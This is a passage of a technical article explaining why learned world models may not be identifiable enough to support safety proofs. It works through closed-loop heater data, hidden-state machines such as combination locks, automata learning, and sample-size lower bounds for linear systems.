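# Identifiability limits on learning world models for safety verification

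## What a safety proof needs from a learned model

A world model is a mathematical or learned description of how an environment changes in response to actions. Engineers use world models to plan, to train controllers and, in some fields, to prove that a system will stay out of danger. Such a proof is about the model, and it applies to the real system only if the model stands in the right relation to that system. When the model is learned from data, there may be several candidates that more data of the same kind could not distinguish. A model is identifiable when ideal, unlimited data of a stated kind would leave exactly one candidate within a stated class. Economists developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s. Control engineers adopted it for system identification, which means building models of machines and processes from measurements, and studied it heavily in the 1970s.

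Most of the vocabulary comes from control theory. The state of a system consists of the quantities that, with future inputs and noise, fix how it evolves; for a pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. An input is whatever someone can choose, such as the torque of a motor. An observation is what the sensors return, which may be the whole state, a part of it or a blurred version. A trajectory is the sequence of such values over time. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, write the linear case as

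x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t),  y(t) = C·x(t) + v(t),

where x is the state, u the input, y the observation, and w and v are noise in the process and in the sensors. Learning the model means estimating the matrices A, B and C. World models built from neural networks have the same outline. In the definition that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, the model condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state, then outputs a probability distribution over what follows a given action. That internal state need not match the physical one. Two histories can look the same for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that decides which action is safe.

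A proof needs two more ingredients. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind several programmes seeking such proofs for AI, calls them the safety specification and the verifier. The specification states precisely what must not happen, for instance that the state must never enter a certain region. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, relative to the world model. One common method starts from the set of all initial states and applies the model to the whole set, under every allowed input and disturbance, to get the set of states possible one step later. Repeating this calculation, which uses only the model and never the real system, gives the reachable set for each later step. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano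 and colleagues, 2026) reduces safety to checking that none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region.

### When data single out one model

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) starts from the definition statisticians agree on. Each parameter value θ in a class of models produces a probability distribution P(θ) over the data. The parameter is identifiable if the map from θ to P(θ) is one-to-one, so that different parameter values never produce the same distribution. Because the definition refers to whole distributions rather than samples, it separates identifiability from problems that more data would solve. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term in 1949, intended this separation.

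Identifiability always refers to a class of models, because a one-to-one map needs a domain. For example, two points determine one straight line, but infinitely many parabolas pass through them. An identifiability theorem therefore assumes that the true model is in the class. Data can refute that assumption, but agreement with the data does not prove it.

Uniqueness may also hold only up to a change of coordinates. Suppose a system has a single state x, which obeys x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), and a sensor that returns y = c·x with an unknown scale c. Replacing x with z = 2x, doubling b and halving c gives identical readings for every possible input. The data can therefore determine a and the product of b and c, but not b and c separately. This doesn't matter for a specification about the readings, but a specification about the true value of x also requires the scale. Basse and Bojinov extend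 their definition to cover whether the data determine some function of the parameters, even when they do not determine the parameters themselves. Safety claims usually concern such a function.

### A heater that never runs without its controller

Let x(t) be the deviation of a temperature from its target, in degrees, and u(t) the heater's power above or below the level that holds the target steady. The heater obeys

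x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t).

The number a is the share of a deviation that survives one step if nobody corrects it, and b is the effect of one unit of power. In an ordinary room a lies below 1, because heat leaks away. A value above 1 describes a process that feeds its own heat, such as a chemical reactor near runaway. All the data come from one controller, u = −0.8x, and substituting it gives

x(t+1) = (a − 0.8b)·x(t).

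In the records, every deviation halves at each step, so a − 0.8b = 0.5. This is one equation with two unknowns, and both a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and a = 1.3, b = 1 satisfy it. If someone switches the control off, u = 0 and the power stays at its steady level. Starting from a deviation of one degree, the model with a = 0.9 then predicts 0.35 degrees after ten steps and a slow return to the target, while the model with a = 1.3 predicts 13.8 degrees and growth without limit.

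More data of this kind do not help the engineer separate a from b. With a random disturbance added, ordinary least squares estimates the coefficient 0.5 from 10,000 readings with a standard error of about 0.009, according to the classical formula that Tsiamis and colleagues quote for a system with one state. The engineer then knows a − 0.8b to two decimals but still cannot tell whether a is 0.9 or 1.3.

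This difficulty is old and common. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived exact conditions for linear, noise-free feedback with no outside signal. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, teaches nearly the same example, in which all the pairs on a line fit equally well. Industrial data are commonly recorded while a controller is running. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) lists heating systems among the installations where data accumulate around the clock and switching off the controller is too expensive. Sometimes the controller is also unknown, which makes identification harder. In the process studied in *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025), both parameters are identifiable in open loop, but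 under feedback one of them cannot be distinguished from the controller's gain.

Small changes to the experiment would show which model of the heater is right. If the engineer runs it for a while with u = −0.4x, deviations shrink to 0.7 of their size under the first model and to 0.9 under the second; Pelckmans shows that any two different gains are enough. Adding an outside signal v to the controller's output also works, since the heater then obeys x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + b·v(t) and b can be estimated. A theorem of Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković in *Informative data* implies that a constant nonzero v is enough for this heater. If there are random disturbances and the controller also reacts to the previous reading, no added signal is needed, because one coefficient then depends on b but not on a. Prior knowledge can also distinguish the models without an experiment. A data sheet stating b = 0.5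 fixes a at 0.9, and a physical argument that the process cannot heat itself narrows the model class enough to exclude the second model.

The original records are enough to prove some claims. As long as the controller u = −0.8x keeps running, every pair on the line predicts that deviations halve, so a one-degree deviation never grows to ten degrees, whichever pair is true. *Informativity for Data-driven Prediction* (2026) makes the same point for linear systems in general. In its numerical example, the data do not identify the system but still uniquely determine its response to certain future inputs.

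Which gaps in a learned model matter depends on the safety claim. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) studies the same one-state system under the controller that is best when power use is not penalized, u = −(a/b)·x, which aims to cancel each deviation in one step. Data from that controller determine only the ratio a/b. The controller needs only that ratio, so an error that scales a and b by the same factor does not affect control, but it can invalidate a claim about what happens when control fails. For example, the pairs (0.9, 0.5) and (1.8, 1) have the same ratio, but with the control off, deviations shrink in the first system and grow without bound in the second.

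### Four questions to keep apart

The heater's data are inadequate for one reason. Other learned models fail for other reasons and need different remedies, so it helps to ask four questions separately.

A model is determined in principle if all the experiments that the available inputs and sensors permit would settle it. They would for the heater, since any two different pairs respond differently to some input, but not for the sensor of unknown scale. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) makes this distinction precise for linear systems with a given starting state. It defines the set of systems that no choice of input could distinguish, and the larger set that one actual experiment left open. A sufficiently varied input shrinks the larger set to the smaller one. Even then, the data determine the dynamics only on the part of the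 state space that can be reached from the starting state using the inputs, and two systems that agree there may behave quite differently from a new starting state.

The data must contain enough excitation, meaning variation in the inputs or the noise that reveals the responses one wants to learn. The heater data fail this requirement because the input was always the same multiple of the state. Gevers and colleagues treat identifiability as a property of how the model is parametrised and informativeness as a property of the data, and an engineer needs both. For linear systems, one can check for sufficient excitation by computing the rank of a matrix, as the chain of coupled states will illustrate.

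A safety proof needs a model learned from enough samples. Tsiamis and colleagues define sample complexity as the smallest number of observations after which the estimate lies within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, for every system in the class. In their one-state example, after an initial period, this number grows like 1/ε² and only logarithmically in 1/δ, so ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times the data, while higher confidence requires little more. These results assume excitation. The heater's one controller does not provide it, so no finite number of samples is enough to estimate the heater's a.

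A safety proof needs a model that can be computed in reasonable time. For the heater, least squares takes an instant. In other classes, the data may contain enough information to identify the model, but finding it may still be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) cites E. Mark Gold's 1978 proof that finding the smallest finite automaton consistent with given examples is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved random state drives the observations, are also hard to learn from ordinary samples, on standard cryptographic assumptions. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) shows that efficient algorithms exist if the learner can request continuations of chosen histories, so better access to the system can make the computation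 easier too.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose the true heater has a = 1.3 and b = 1, and the learning algorithm returns a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The parameter error, the distance between estimated and true coefficients, is 0.4 in a and 0.5 in b. The one-step prediction error, the gap between the predicted and actual next state, is zero on every recorded transition. But the reachable sets differ greatly. If the control is off and the temperature starts within one degree of the target, the model's reachable set after ten steps extends 0.35 degrees on either side of the target, while the true one extends 13.8 degrees. A verifier using the learned model would therefore prove that the temperature is within 0.35 degrees of the target after ten steps, which is false for the true heater.

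These errors can vary independently. *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization* (2026) describes the opposite case, a simulated system in which the experimenters weakened the excitation of one stable component. Estimates of that component can get worse with hardly any effect on whether the resulting controller stabilises the system, because the component decays on its own.

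A bound on one-step error limits the error over a trajectory if it holds at every state and action the system might visit. *SAD-Flower* (2025), a paper on planning with learned dynamics, has a lemma of this kind. Let ζ bound the one-step error and let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two states. If the model and the system start in the same state and take the same actions, each step multiplies the gap between the predicted and true states by at most L and adds at most ζ, so after t steps the gap is at most ζ·(1 + L + … + L^(t−1)). With ζ = 0.1 degrees, the bound after ten steps is 0.65 degrees if L = 0.9 and 4.3 degrees if L = 1.3.

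An average prediction score does not provide such a bound. A model that misses by 0.01 degrees on 9,999 transitions and by 5 degrees on one has a mean error of 0.0105 degrees, barely higher than it would be without the bad transition, yet a claim about every behaviour has to cover that transition. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, make this objection to classical identification, which fits models to average error and does not bound how far the real system can deviate. The average also covers only situations that arose under the behaviour policy, the rule that chose the recorded actions. The heater's perfect score comes entirely from hours when its controller was on. A planner can make the error worse, as Wang and colleagues note, because a search for the best predicted outcome favours actions whose results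 the model overestimates.

Even a per-step guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a safety proof on that model guarantees that the real system stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the guaranteed probability is about 37%. The true probability may be far higher, since not every model error leads to harm, but the proof does not establish this.

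A proof needs containment, meaning that the model allows every behaviour of the real system. Such a model is called an over-approximation, and it may also allow many behaviours that the real system never shows. If none of the model's behaviours enters the unsafe region, none of the real system's does either. An over-approximation can still be a poor forecaster, as the heater shows. Suppose we know from a data sheet only that b lies between 0.5 and 1. By the recorded equation, a then lies between 0.9 and 1.3, so with the control off, the model allows the next deviation to be anything from 0.9 to 1.3 times the present one. Starting from one degree, the deviation after eight steps can be anywhere from 0.43 to 8.2 degrees. That range is too wide for a useful forecast, but it proves that an eight-step control failure keeps the deviation below ten degrees, whatever the true value of a. At nine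 steps the upper limit reaches 10.6 degrees and the proof fails. If a is really 0.9, this is a false alarm, which is a risk of using a wide model.

The degree of containment a proof requires depends on the specification. Lützow and colleagues distinguish three grades. Reachset conformance requires the model's set of possible outputs at each time step to include the real system's. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce every complete sequence of the system's outputs, and simulation conformance every joint sequence of states and outputs. The first two differ for a pendulum that hangs at rest and is pushed once, to an angle of d or −d. In the paper's simplified calculation, the pendulum has the same angle at the next step. The possible angles at both steps are d and −d, but considering each step separately also allows a jump from d to −d, which happens in no run. This jump doesn't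 affect a proof that the angle never exceeds 2d, but proving a claim about the order of events requires trace conformance.

Full containment must hold for every test case and every disturbance, which a finite set of measurements cannot prove on its own. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that one can check conformance for the available samples but not prove it in general. A proof needs further assumptions, such as a bound on the noise, a restricted class of models, or a single probability distribution that generates both past and future cases.

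## A machine with hidden internal states

The heater's sensor measured the heater's whole state, but nobody varied the input. With many digital systems, such as protocol servers and machine controllers, an engineer can send any input and read every output but cannot see the internal state. The simplest model of such a system is a finite state machine, which has a finite number of states, including an initial state. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to a next state, and both depend only on the input and the current state.

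*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses a turnstile as an example. Its inputs are a coin and a push. Pushing the locked bar has no effect. A coin unlocks the bar without any visible response, and the next push lets a person through. Suppose that the bar then locks again. An observer who sees only coins, pushes and people has to infer that there are two states. To make the inference as easy as possible, assume that there is no noise, that a reset button returns the machine to its initial state, and that the same sequence of inputs after a reset always has the same result.

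### What a finite experiment leaves open

Even under these conditions, no finite experiment can determine which machine is in the box. Edward F. Moore proved this in 1956, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. Whatever tests someone has performed, another machine would have passed them all but would behave differently in some further test. Vaandrager and Melse argue that if the longest test has N inputs, a machine can copy the turnstile for N inputs and then do something else. For example, a turnstile that stays open after the thousandth coin would pass every test that uses fewer coins. It needs many more than two states because it has to store the count.

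If we know a limit on the number of states, a finite number of tests is enough to determine the machine's behaviour completely. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) uses the classical fact that if two machines with at most n states each differ at all, they differ on some string of at most 2n − 1 inputs. We therefore only need the responses to all strings of that length. If we know that the turnstile has at most two states, eight strings of three inputs are enough. With p possible inputs, there are p^(2n−1) strings, or ten trillion for ten inputs and seven states.

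A useful limit on the number of states is also hard to find. A controller with ten bits of memory certainly has at most 1,024 states, but with that limit, even for only two inputs, the method would require 2^2047 strings, a number with 617 digits.

### The combination lock

Moore also described the kind of machine that is hardest to test. One example is a lock with ten keys and a code of six key presses. Its seven states correspond to the number of correct presses so far, from zero to six. The right key moves the lock forward one state, and a wrong key sends it back to the start. Every press produces the same click until the lock reaches the seventh state, where an alarm goes on and stays on until a reset. The safety specification is that the alarm never goes on.

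There are a million possible codes, and so a million such locks. The compatible set, meaning all models in a class that could have produced the recorded data, initially includes these locks and a harmless one-state machine that always clicks. Each time the tester resets the machine, enters six keys and hears only clicks, exactly one lock is eliminated. After 999,999 failures, one lock and the harmless machine remain, so the tester may need a million sequences to reach the unsafe state.

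A cleverer order of testing does not avoid this. Peled and colleagues prove that any fixed strategy needs at least p^(n−1) inputs in the worst case, which here is a million. In a shorter experiment, at least one code is never entered as an unbroken run of keys, and the lock with that code would have produced the same clicks as the harmless machine. But someone who knows the code can demonstrate the danger with six key presses. Random testing works poorly here, as it does for any rare event, because the harmless model is wrong about only one of the million codes.

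Peled and colleagues call these locks pathological. In almost all machines with randomly drawn transitions, every reachable state is only a few inputs away, and a test of polynomial length finds an error if there is one. However, engineers design passwords, handshakes between computers and industrial interlocks to require a particular sequence. Even for a random machine, ruling out every other machine within the state limit takes exponentially many tests.

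### States as classes of histories

The Myhill–Nerode theorem defines a machine's hidden states through its behaviour, so learning them has a clear meaning even though they can't be observed. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) states the theorem for machines that output yes or no for each input string. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the machine gives the same output for u followed by w as for v followed by w. A finite-state machine can produce the behaviour if and only if there are finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class.

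For the turnstile, all histories that end in a coin form one class. The empty history and all histories that end in a push form the other. The lock has seven classes. Researchers now apply the same criterion to the maps implicit in sequence models.

The theorem also shows that complete knowledge of a machine's behaviour determines the smallest machine that produces it, up to the names of its states, much as readings from the sensor of unknown scale determined a system only up to a change of units. Circuits with different wiring can implement the same machine, so inputs and outputs alone are not enough to verify that a component inside never overheats.

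### Learning with a teacher

Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, turns the theorem into a procedure. It assumes a teacher who answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks for the machine's answer to one chosen string. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed model is right about every string. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a string on which the model and the machine differ.

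Suppose a small lock has two keys, a and b, and the code ab. The learner keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Each cell records whether the alarm is on after that history is followed by that continuation. Two histories with different rows must lead to different states.

At first the only continuation is the empty one. The alarm is off after no keys, after a and after b, so all the rows agree and the learner proposes a model with one state and no alarm. In reply to the equivalence query, the teacher returns the counterexample ab. In a common variant of the algorithm, the learner now adds every ending of the counterexample as a column and fills the table with membership queries. The history a gets a row of its own, because pressing b after it turns the alarm on. The learner then extends each distinct history by one key. If the new row matches an old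 one, the table has revealed a transition; if it doesn't, the table has revealed a new state. The procedure finds three distinct rows:

| Keys pressed so far | No further key | Then b | Then a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | off | on |
| a | off | on | off |
| a, b | on | on | on |

The rows for b and for aa match the first row, and any key after ab leaves the alarm on. The learner proposes this three-state machine, and the teacher accepts it. The whole run takes fifteen membership queries and two equivalence queries.

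The lecture slides *Advanced Automata Theory 11 Regular Languages and Learning Theory* show that the learner needs at most one equivalence query per state. They also show that the number of membership queries is at most the product of the number of states, the total length of the counterexamples plus one, and the number of inputs plus one. For the lock with ten keys, if the teacher's counterexample is the code itself, this gives at most 7 × 7 × 11 = 539 membership queries. Without a teacher to supply the code, the learner may have to try a million sequences to find it.

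A learner can make membership queries to a real environment by resetting the machine and trying a string, but it can't make equivalence queries. For both locks, the learner first proposed a machine without an alarm, which a verifier would have proved safe. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, note that random examples can replace the equivalence queries, but success then means only that the model is probably accurate on examples from the same distribution. The model without an alarm is wrong on one in a million random six-key codes.

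### Testing in place of the teacher

Engineers usually approximate the equivalence query by conformance testing, in which they check a black box against a model using a prepared set of input strings. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently found the standard construction, the W-method. Each test brings the machine to one of the model's states, feeds it an arbitrary string, and then feeds it a string chosen to show whether it has ended in the state the model predicts. If the black box passes every test and has no more states than the model, it is equivalent to the model on all of the infinitely many input strings. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) notes that this requires only polynomially many tests.

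Allowing for extra states makes the tests much longer. If the model has n states and the real machine may have up to m, the arbitrary middle part must run to m − n + 1 inputs. Peled and colleagues put the total length of the tests at about n²·m·p^(m−n+1), where p is the number of possible inputs. With ten possible inputs, each extra state multiplies that length by more than ten. Vaandrager and Melse stress that adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states. If a model with seven states omits such a variable, the real machine may have fourteen, and allowing for the extra seven makes the tests more than ten million times longer.

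Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with the assumption that every state of the real machine is at most k inputs away from one reached by a listed set of strings. The number of extra states this permits grows exponentially in k, and they prove that some established methods, including the W-method, already give complete tests under it. The assumption suits machines with many faults close to normal operation. It changes little for the lock, because the alarm is six presses from the start and a tester who begins with the harmless model has to choose k = 6. Large input sets make even small values of k impractical, since 200 inputs already give eight million strings of length three.

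### Verifying while learning

An engineer who cares about one specification may not need to learn the whole machine. In black box checking, Peled and colleagues check each learned model against the specification during learning. If the verifier finds a violation in the model, the tester runs the same input string on the real machine. If the machine also violates the specification, the error is real. Otherwise, the string is a counterexample that improves the model. If the model satisfies the specification, conformance tests look for a difference between the model and the machine, assuming first that the machine has no more states than the model, then one more, and so on up to the known limit. If the tests reach the limit without finding a difference, the real machine satisfies the specification.

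For a specification about an event such as the alarm, an error found in this way is certain whatever the number of states, but a verdict of safety depends on the limit. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this difference matters in practice, using 77 systems simulated from models that earlier researchers had learned from real protocol software and industrial controllers. The systems had 310 known violations of safety properties, and an average run found 278 of them. For the 118 violations in systems that ordinary learning could model completely, black box checking needed on average 3% of the queries used to learn the full model. Models with about 14 states were enough to expose five violations in a controller with 3,966 states.

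On systems that satisfied at least one of their properties, the method needed 92% as many queries as full learning to finish. Even this figure makes the method look better than it would in practice, because the experimenters had the true models and stopped once the learned model was correct. Without the true models, their random tester would never have stopped. Pellen and colleagues conclude that certainty about a learned model requires strong and typically unrealistic assumptions, such as a limit on the number of states, and that the method's main purpose should be to find errors quickly.

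Some proofs of safety need no such limit. Suppose the tester of the large lock has tried all 100,000 strings of five keys, each from a reset, and the alarm has stayed off. The compatible set is still infinite, but every machine in it is safe for the first five inputs. If a supervisor resets the lock after every fifth key, the alarm never goes on. This proof assumes that the machine is deterministic and the reset is reliable. A reliable reset is hard to achieve outside software, where reaching an unsafe state may destroy the equipment.

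### Learning from records alone

Many world models are learned from recorded data rather than from experiments the learner chooses. Kearns and Valiant showed that this can make learning computationally infeasible even when the records contain enough information. In their setting, the learner receives random strings, each with the correct yes-or-no answer. They proved that if an efficient algorithm could learn every small finite automaton from such examples, even just well enough to predict answers slightly better than guessing, it could be used to break the RSA cryptosystem.

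In the argument, the learner is an eavesdropper. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message, but decrypting it is easy only with a secret key. The eavesdropper can encrypt her own messages to produce as many examples as she likes of encrypted text with its correct decryption. If she could learn the decryption rule from these examples, she could read other people's messages. Kearns and Valiant constructed the examples so that a small logical formula can compute one bit of the decrypted message. An earlier result by Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth extends the difficulty from formulas to automata.

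Kearns and Valiant's result covers every form of model that a computer can evaluate efficiently, including neural networks. A learner therefore cannot escape it by returning a different kind of model, as it might with Gold's NP-completeness result, which concerned finding the smallest automaton that fits the data. Their result is for the worst case, so particular automata may still be easy to learn. Choosing the strings provably helps, because L* can then learn all finite automata efficiently, with random examples in place of the teacher. But Angluin and Kharitonov proved in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, under similar cryptographic assumptions, that choosing strings does not make it feasible to learn intersections of several automata, which accept a string only if every component does.

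When the black box is a neural network, engineers can often read its weights as well as test it. Several methods extend L* to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, but these methods also need some substitute for the equivalence query. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses the weights instead. It combines automata learning with abstract interpretation, a technique that over-approximates what a program can do on a whole set of inputs at once, so it can handle very large or infinite input alphabets. The resulting guarantee covers responses that no test has triggered, but it applies only to the network's responses, not to those of an environment the network models.

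## A chain of coupled states: excitation and sample size

A learner could find the combination lock's dangerous state only by entering a long sequence of inputs. A coefficient in a linear system can be hidden in a similar way, behind a chain of states that each pass on only part of the signal they receive. For linear systems, we can work out from theory how many noisy measurements a learner needs, and for some chains that number grows exponentially with the chain's length.

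### Inputs that vary enough

The standard test of whether an input varied enough uses a Hankel matrix, whose columns are overlapping windows of the recorded inputs. With five inputs and windows of length three, the columns are the first to third inputs, the second to fourth, and the third to fifth. The input is persistently exciting of order three if this matrix has rank three, meaning no row is a linear combination of the others. The inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 pass because every row and every column contains a single 1. A constant input fails because all the rows are equal. The inputs from the heater's controller also fail because each was half the one before, so each row is half the row above it and the rank is one.

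In 2005, Jan C. Willems and colleagues proved a result now known as the fundamental lemma. It applies to noise-free linear systems that are controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can bring them from any state to any other. If such a system has n state variables and the recorded input is persistently exciting of order n + L, then the input-output sequences of length L that the system can produce are exactly the weighted sums of recorded windows of that length.

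The heater has one state, so for sequences of two steps the input must be persistently exciting of order three. Suppose that a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and that the engineer disconnects the controller, starts at the target temperature and applies the powers 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The recording contains four windows:

| First step of window | Power at the two steps | Deviation at the two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
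| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.45 |

To predict the effect of a power of −1 at a deviation of 2 degrees, the engineer multiplies the last window by four and subtracts the window above it. The result has powers −1 and 0 and deviations 2 and 1.3. The heater's equation gives the same answer, 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3, but the engineer did not have to estimate a or b.

An input that fails the test may still be informative from some starting states. With a constant power of 1, a heater that starts at the target moves to 0.5 and then to 0.95 degrees, which is enough to determine both a and b. But a heater that starts at 5 degrees stays there, and the engineer learns only that 5a + b = 5. An input that passes the test works from every starting state. *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Borghesi, Baroncini et al., 2025) also cites a proof that, among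 stable systems with a single input, an input rich enough for one is rich enough for all.

A rank test can only be passed or failed. The inputs 0, 0, 0.001, 0, 0 also pass, although a learner with a noisy thermometer would learn almost nothing from them. Borghesi and colleagues distinguish Willems's condition from an older one, from the 1970s, that also specifies how strong the signal must be. Under the older condition, the signal must have at least a fixed amount of energy in every direction within every time window of a fixed length. When measurements are noisy, this strength largely determines how much data a learner needs.

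### When the sensors show only part of the state

Willems's lemma uses only inputs and outputs, so it also applies when the sensors measure only part of the state. Recovering the matrices A, B and C is harder, as the one-dimensional example of a sensor with unknown scale showed. In the general form given by Tsiamis and colleagues, the system with matrices Ξ⁻¹AΞ, Ξ⁻¹B and CΞ, for any invertible matrix Ξ, produces the same outputs from the same inputs as the original system. The data can therefore determine the model only up to a change of coordinates.

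The response to a single pulse of input, given by the products CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, is the same in all coordinates. If the inputs reach every part of the system and the sensors register every part, the data also determine the eigenvalues of A, which control whether deviations grow or die out. As with the unknown scale, checking a specification about an internal temperature requires more information, because each coordinate of the learned state may mix several physical quantities.

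The noise is ambiguous too. A model that uses one random signal as both process noise and sensor noise can produce outputs with exactly the same statistics as a model with two separate noises. Without further knowledge of the noise, an engineer can't tell how much of a fluctuation was real movement and how much was sensor error.

Learners often use a subspace method. They first fit each output as a linear function of the last p inputs and outputs. Ignoring older data biases the fit, but the bias shrinks exponentially as p grows. They then arrange the fitted coefficients in a Hankel matrix and factor it to get one choice of coordinates for the state.

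Hidden states can also greatly increase the data that a guarantee requires. *Symmetric Linear Dynamical Systems are Learnable from Few Observations* (Vu, Lokhov and Vuffray, 2025) studies stable systems with N states, in which any two states affect each other equally, independent noise of equal strength reaches every state, and sensors measure only some of the states. The number of observations needed to learn the couplings among the measured states to a fixed accuracy grows only like log N. The guarantee requires a number that grows like N²·log N for the matrix that describes how measured states influence each other through a hidden one, and like N⁴·log N for the matrix that also involves the dynamics among the hidden states. Even unlimited data determine the hidden coordinates only up to a rotation or reflection.

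Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems*, bound the errors of a wide range of learning methods for systems with inputs and hidden states. With N observations, the gap between a model's average error on the recorded data and its expected error on new data shrinks like 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors. To bound the parameter error as well, they assume that the expected prediction error is strongly convex in the parameters, which implies that it has a single minimum. The engineer must therefore fix the coordinates first, because otherwise many parameter values predict equally well. Even then, the square of the parameter error shrinks like 1/√N, so halving the guaranteed error takes about sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for least squares when the sensors measure the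 whole state.

### How many samples least squares needs

Suppose now that the sensors measure the whole state and that noise of variance σ_w² reaches every state directly. The learner applies random inputs and estimates A and B by least squares. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, start from a guarantee that Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2018. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in A is at most ε if the number of samples N satisfies

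N ≥ c · σ_w²/σ_min(Γ_k) · 1/ε² · (n·log(n/δ) + log det(Γ_N·Γ_k⁻¹)).

The constant c doesn't depend on the system. Tsiamis and colleagues warn that such constants are typically large, so the formula is better for comparing systems than for planning an experiment. The term n·log(n/δ) reflects the number of unknowns. The matrix A has n² entries and each sample supplies n numbers, so the learner needs at least n samples even without noise. The last term measures the state's fluctuations over the whole recording relative to those over a shorter time k. It grows only logarithmically with N if no deviation grows exponentially.

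The matrix Γ_k is the controllability Gramian. If random inputs have variance σ_u², it is the sum of

Aⁱ · (σ_u²·BBᵀ + σ_w²·I) · (Aᵀ)ⁱ

for i from 0 to k − 1. This is the covariance matrix of the state after k steps from zero, so it shows how far inputs and noise typically move the state in each direction. Its smallest singular value, σ_min, is the variance in the direction in which the state moves least. That direction limits the learner, because the effect of a quantity that never changes can't be measured. Halving the variance there doubles the number of samples in the bound.

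Process noise blurs each measurement, but it also excites the system by moving the state. Without any input, these two effects cancel, so the ratio σ_w²/σ_min does not depend on the noise's strength. When noise reaches every state directly, σ_min is at least σ_w², so the ratio is at most 1. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that the number of samples needed then grows only polynomially with the number of states.

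For a system with one state and no input, the state variance settles at σ_w²/(1 − a²), which is about 50 times the noise variance σ_w² for a = 0.99 but only 1.3 times for a = 0.5. The slower system therefore needs about 38 times fewer samples to estimate a with the same accuracy, because each disturbance affects the state for longer. Verifying safety may cancel this advantage, since distinguishing a = 0.99 from an unstable a = 1.01 requires much higher accuracy than distinguishing 0.5 from 0.9.

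Tsiamis and colleagues also review lower bounds, which hold for every algorithm. These depend on 1/ε² and on the number of states in the same way, so in general no other method can do much better than least squares on such systems.

### A signal that fades along the chain

In many machines, inputs and noise reach only a few states directly and the others only through them. A heater may warm one end of a metal bar, for example. Controllability guarantees that every state moves at least a little, but Tsiamis and Pappas prove that this isn't enough for any finite number of samples to suffice for the whole class of controllable systems. They use a system with three states:

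x₁(t+1) = α·x₂(t) + w₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = β·x₃(t)

x₃(t+1) = w₂(t)

Both noises have variance 1, and the system is controllable from them whenever β isn't zero. To estimate α, the learner needs x₂ to vary, but the variance of x₂ is only β². Any algorithm needs at least log(1/(3δ))/(2β²ε²) samples. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.001, that is 95 million, and making β ten times smaller raises the bound a hundredfold. A finite number is enough for any particular system, but if the engineer knows only that β isn't zero, no number fixed in advance is certain to be enough.

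One remedy is to exclude systems that are nearly uncontrollable. The distance from uncontrollability is the size of the smallest change to the system's matrices that would make it uncontrollable. Tsiamis and Pappas call a system robustly controllable if this distance has a positive lower limit, which may shrink gradually as the number of states grows. For the class of systems with n states and a distance of at least 1/(8(n+1)), they prove that any algorithm needs at least

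N ≥ 4^(n−3)/(3ε²) · log(1/δ)

samples in the worst case. Each additional state multiplies this number by four.

The difficult system is a chain in which every coefficient is ρ = 1/4:

x₁(t+1) = ρ·x₁(t) + ρ·x₂(t) + w₁(t)

xᵢ(t+1) = ρ·xᵢ(t) + ρ·xᵢ₊₁(t), for i from 2 to n − 1

xₙ(t+1) = ρ·xₙ(t) + ρ·w₂(t)

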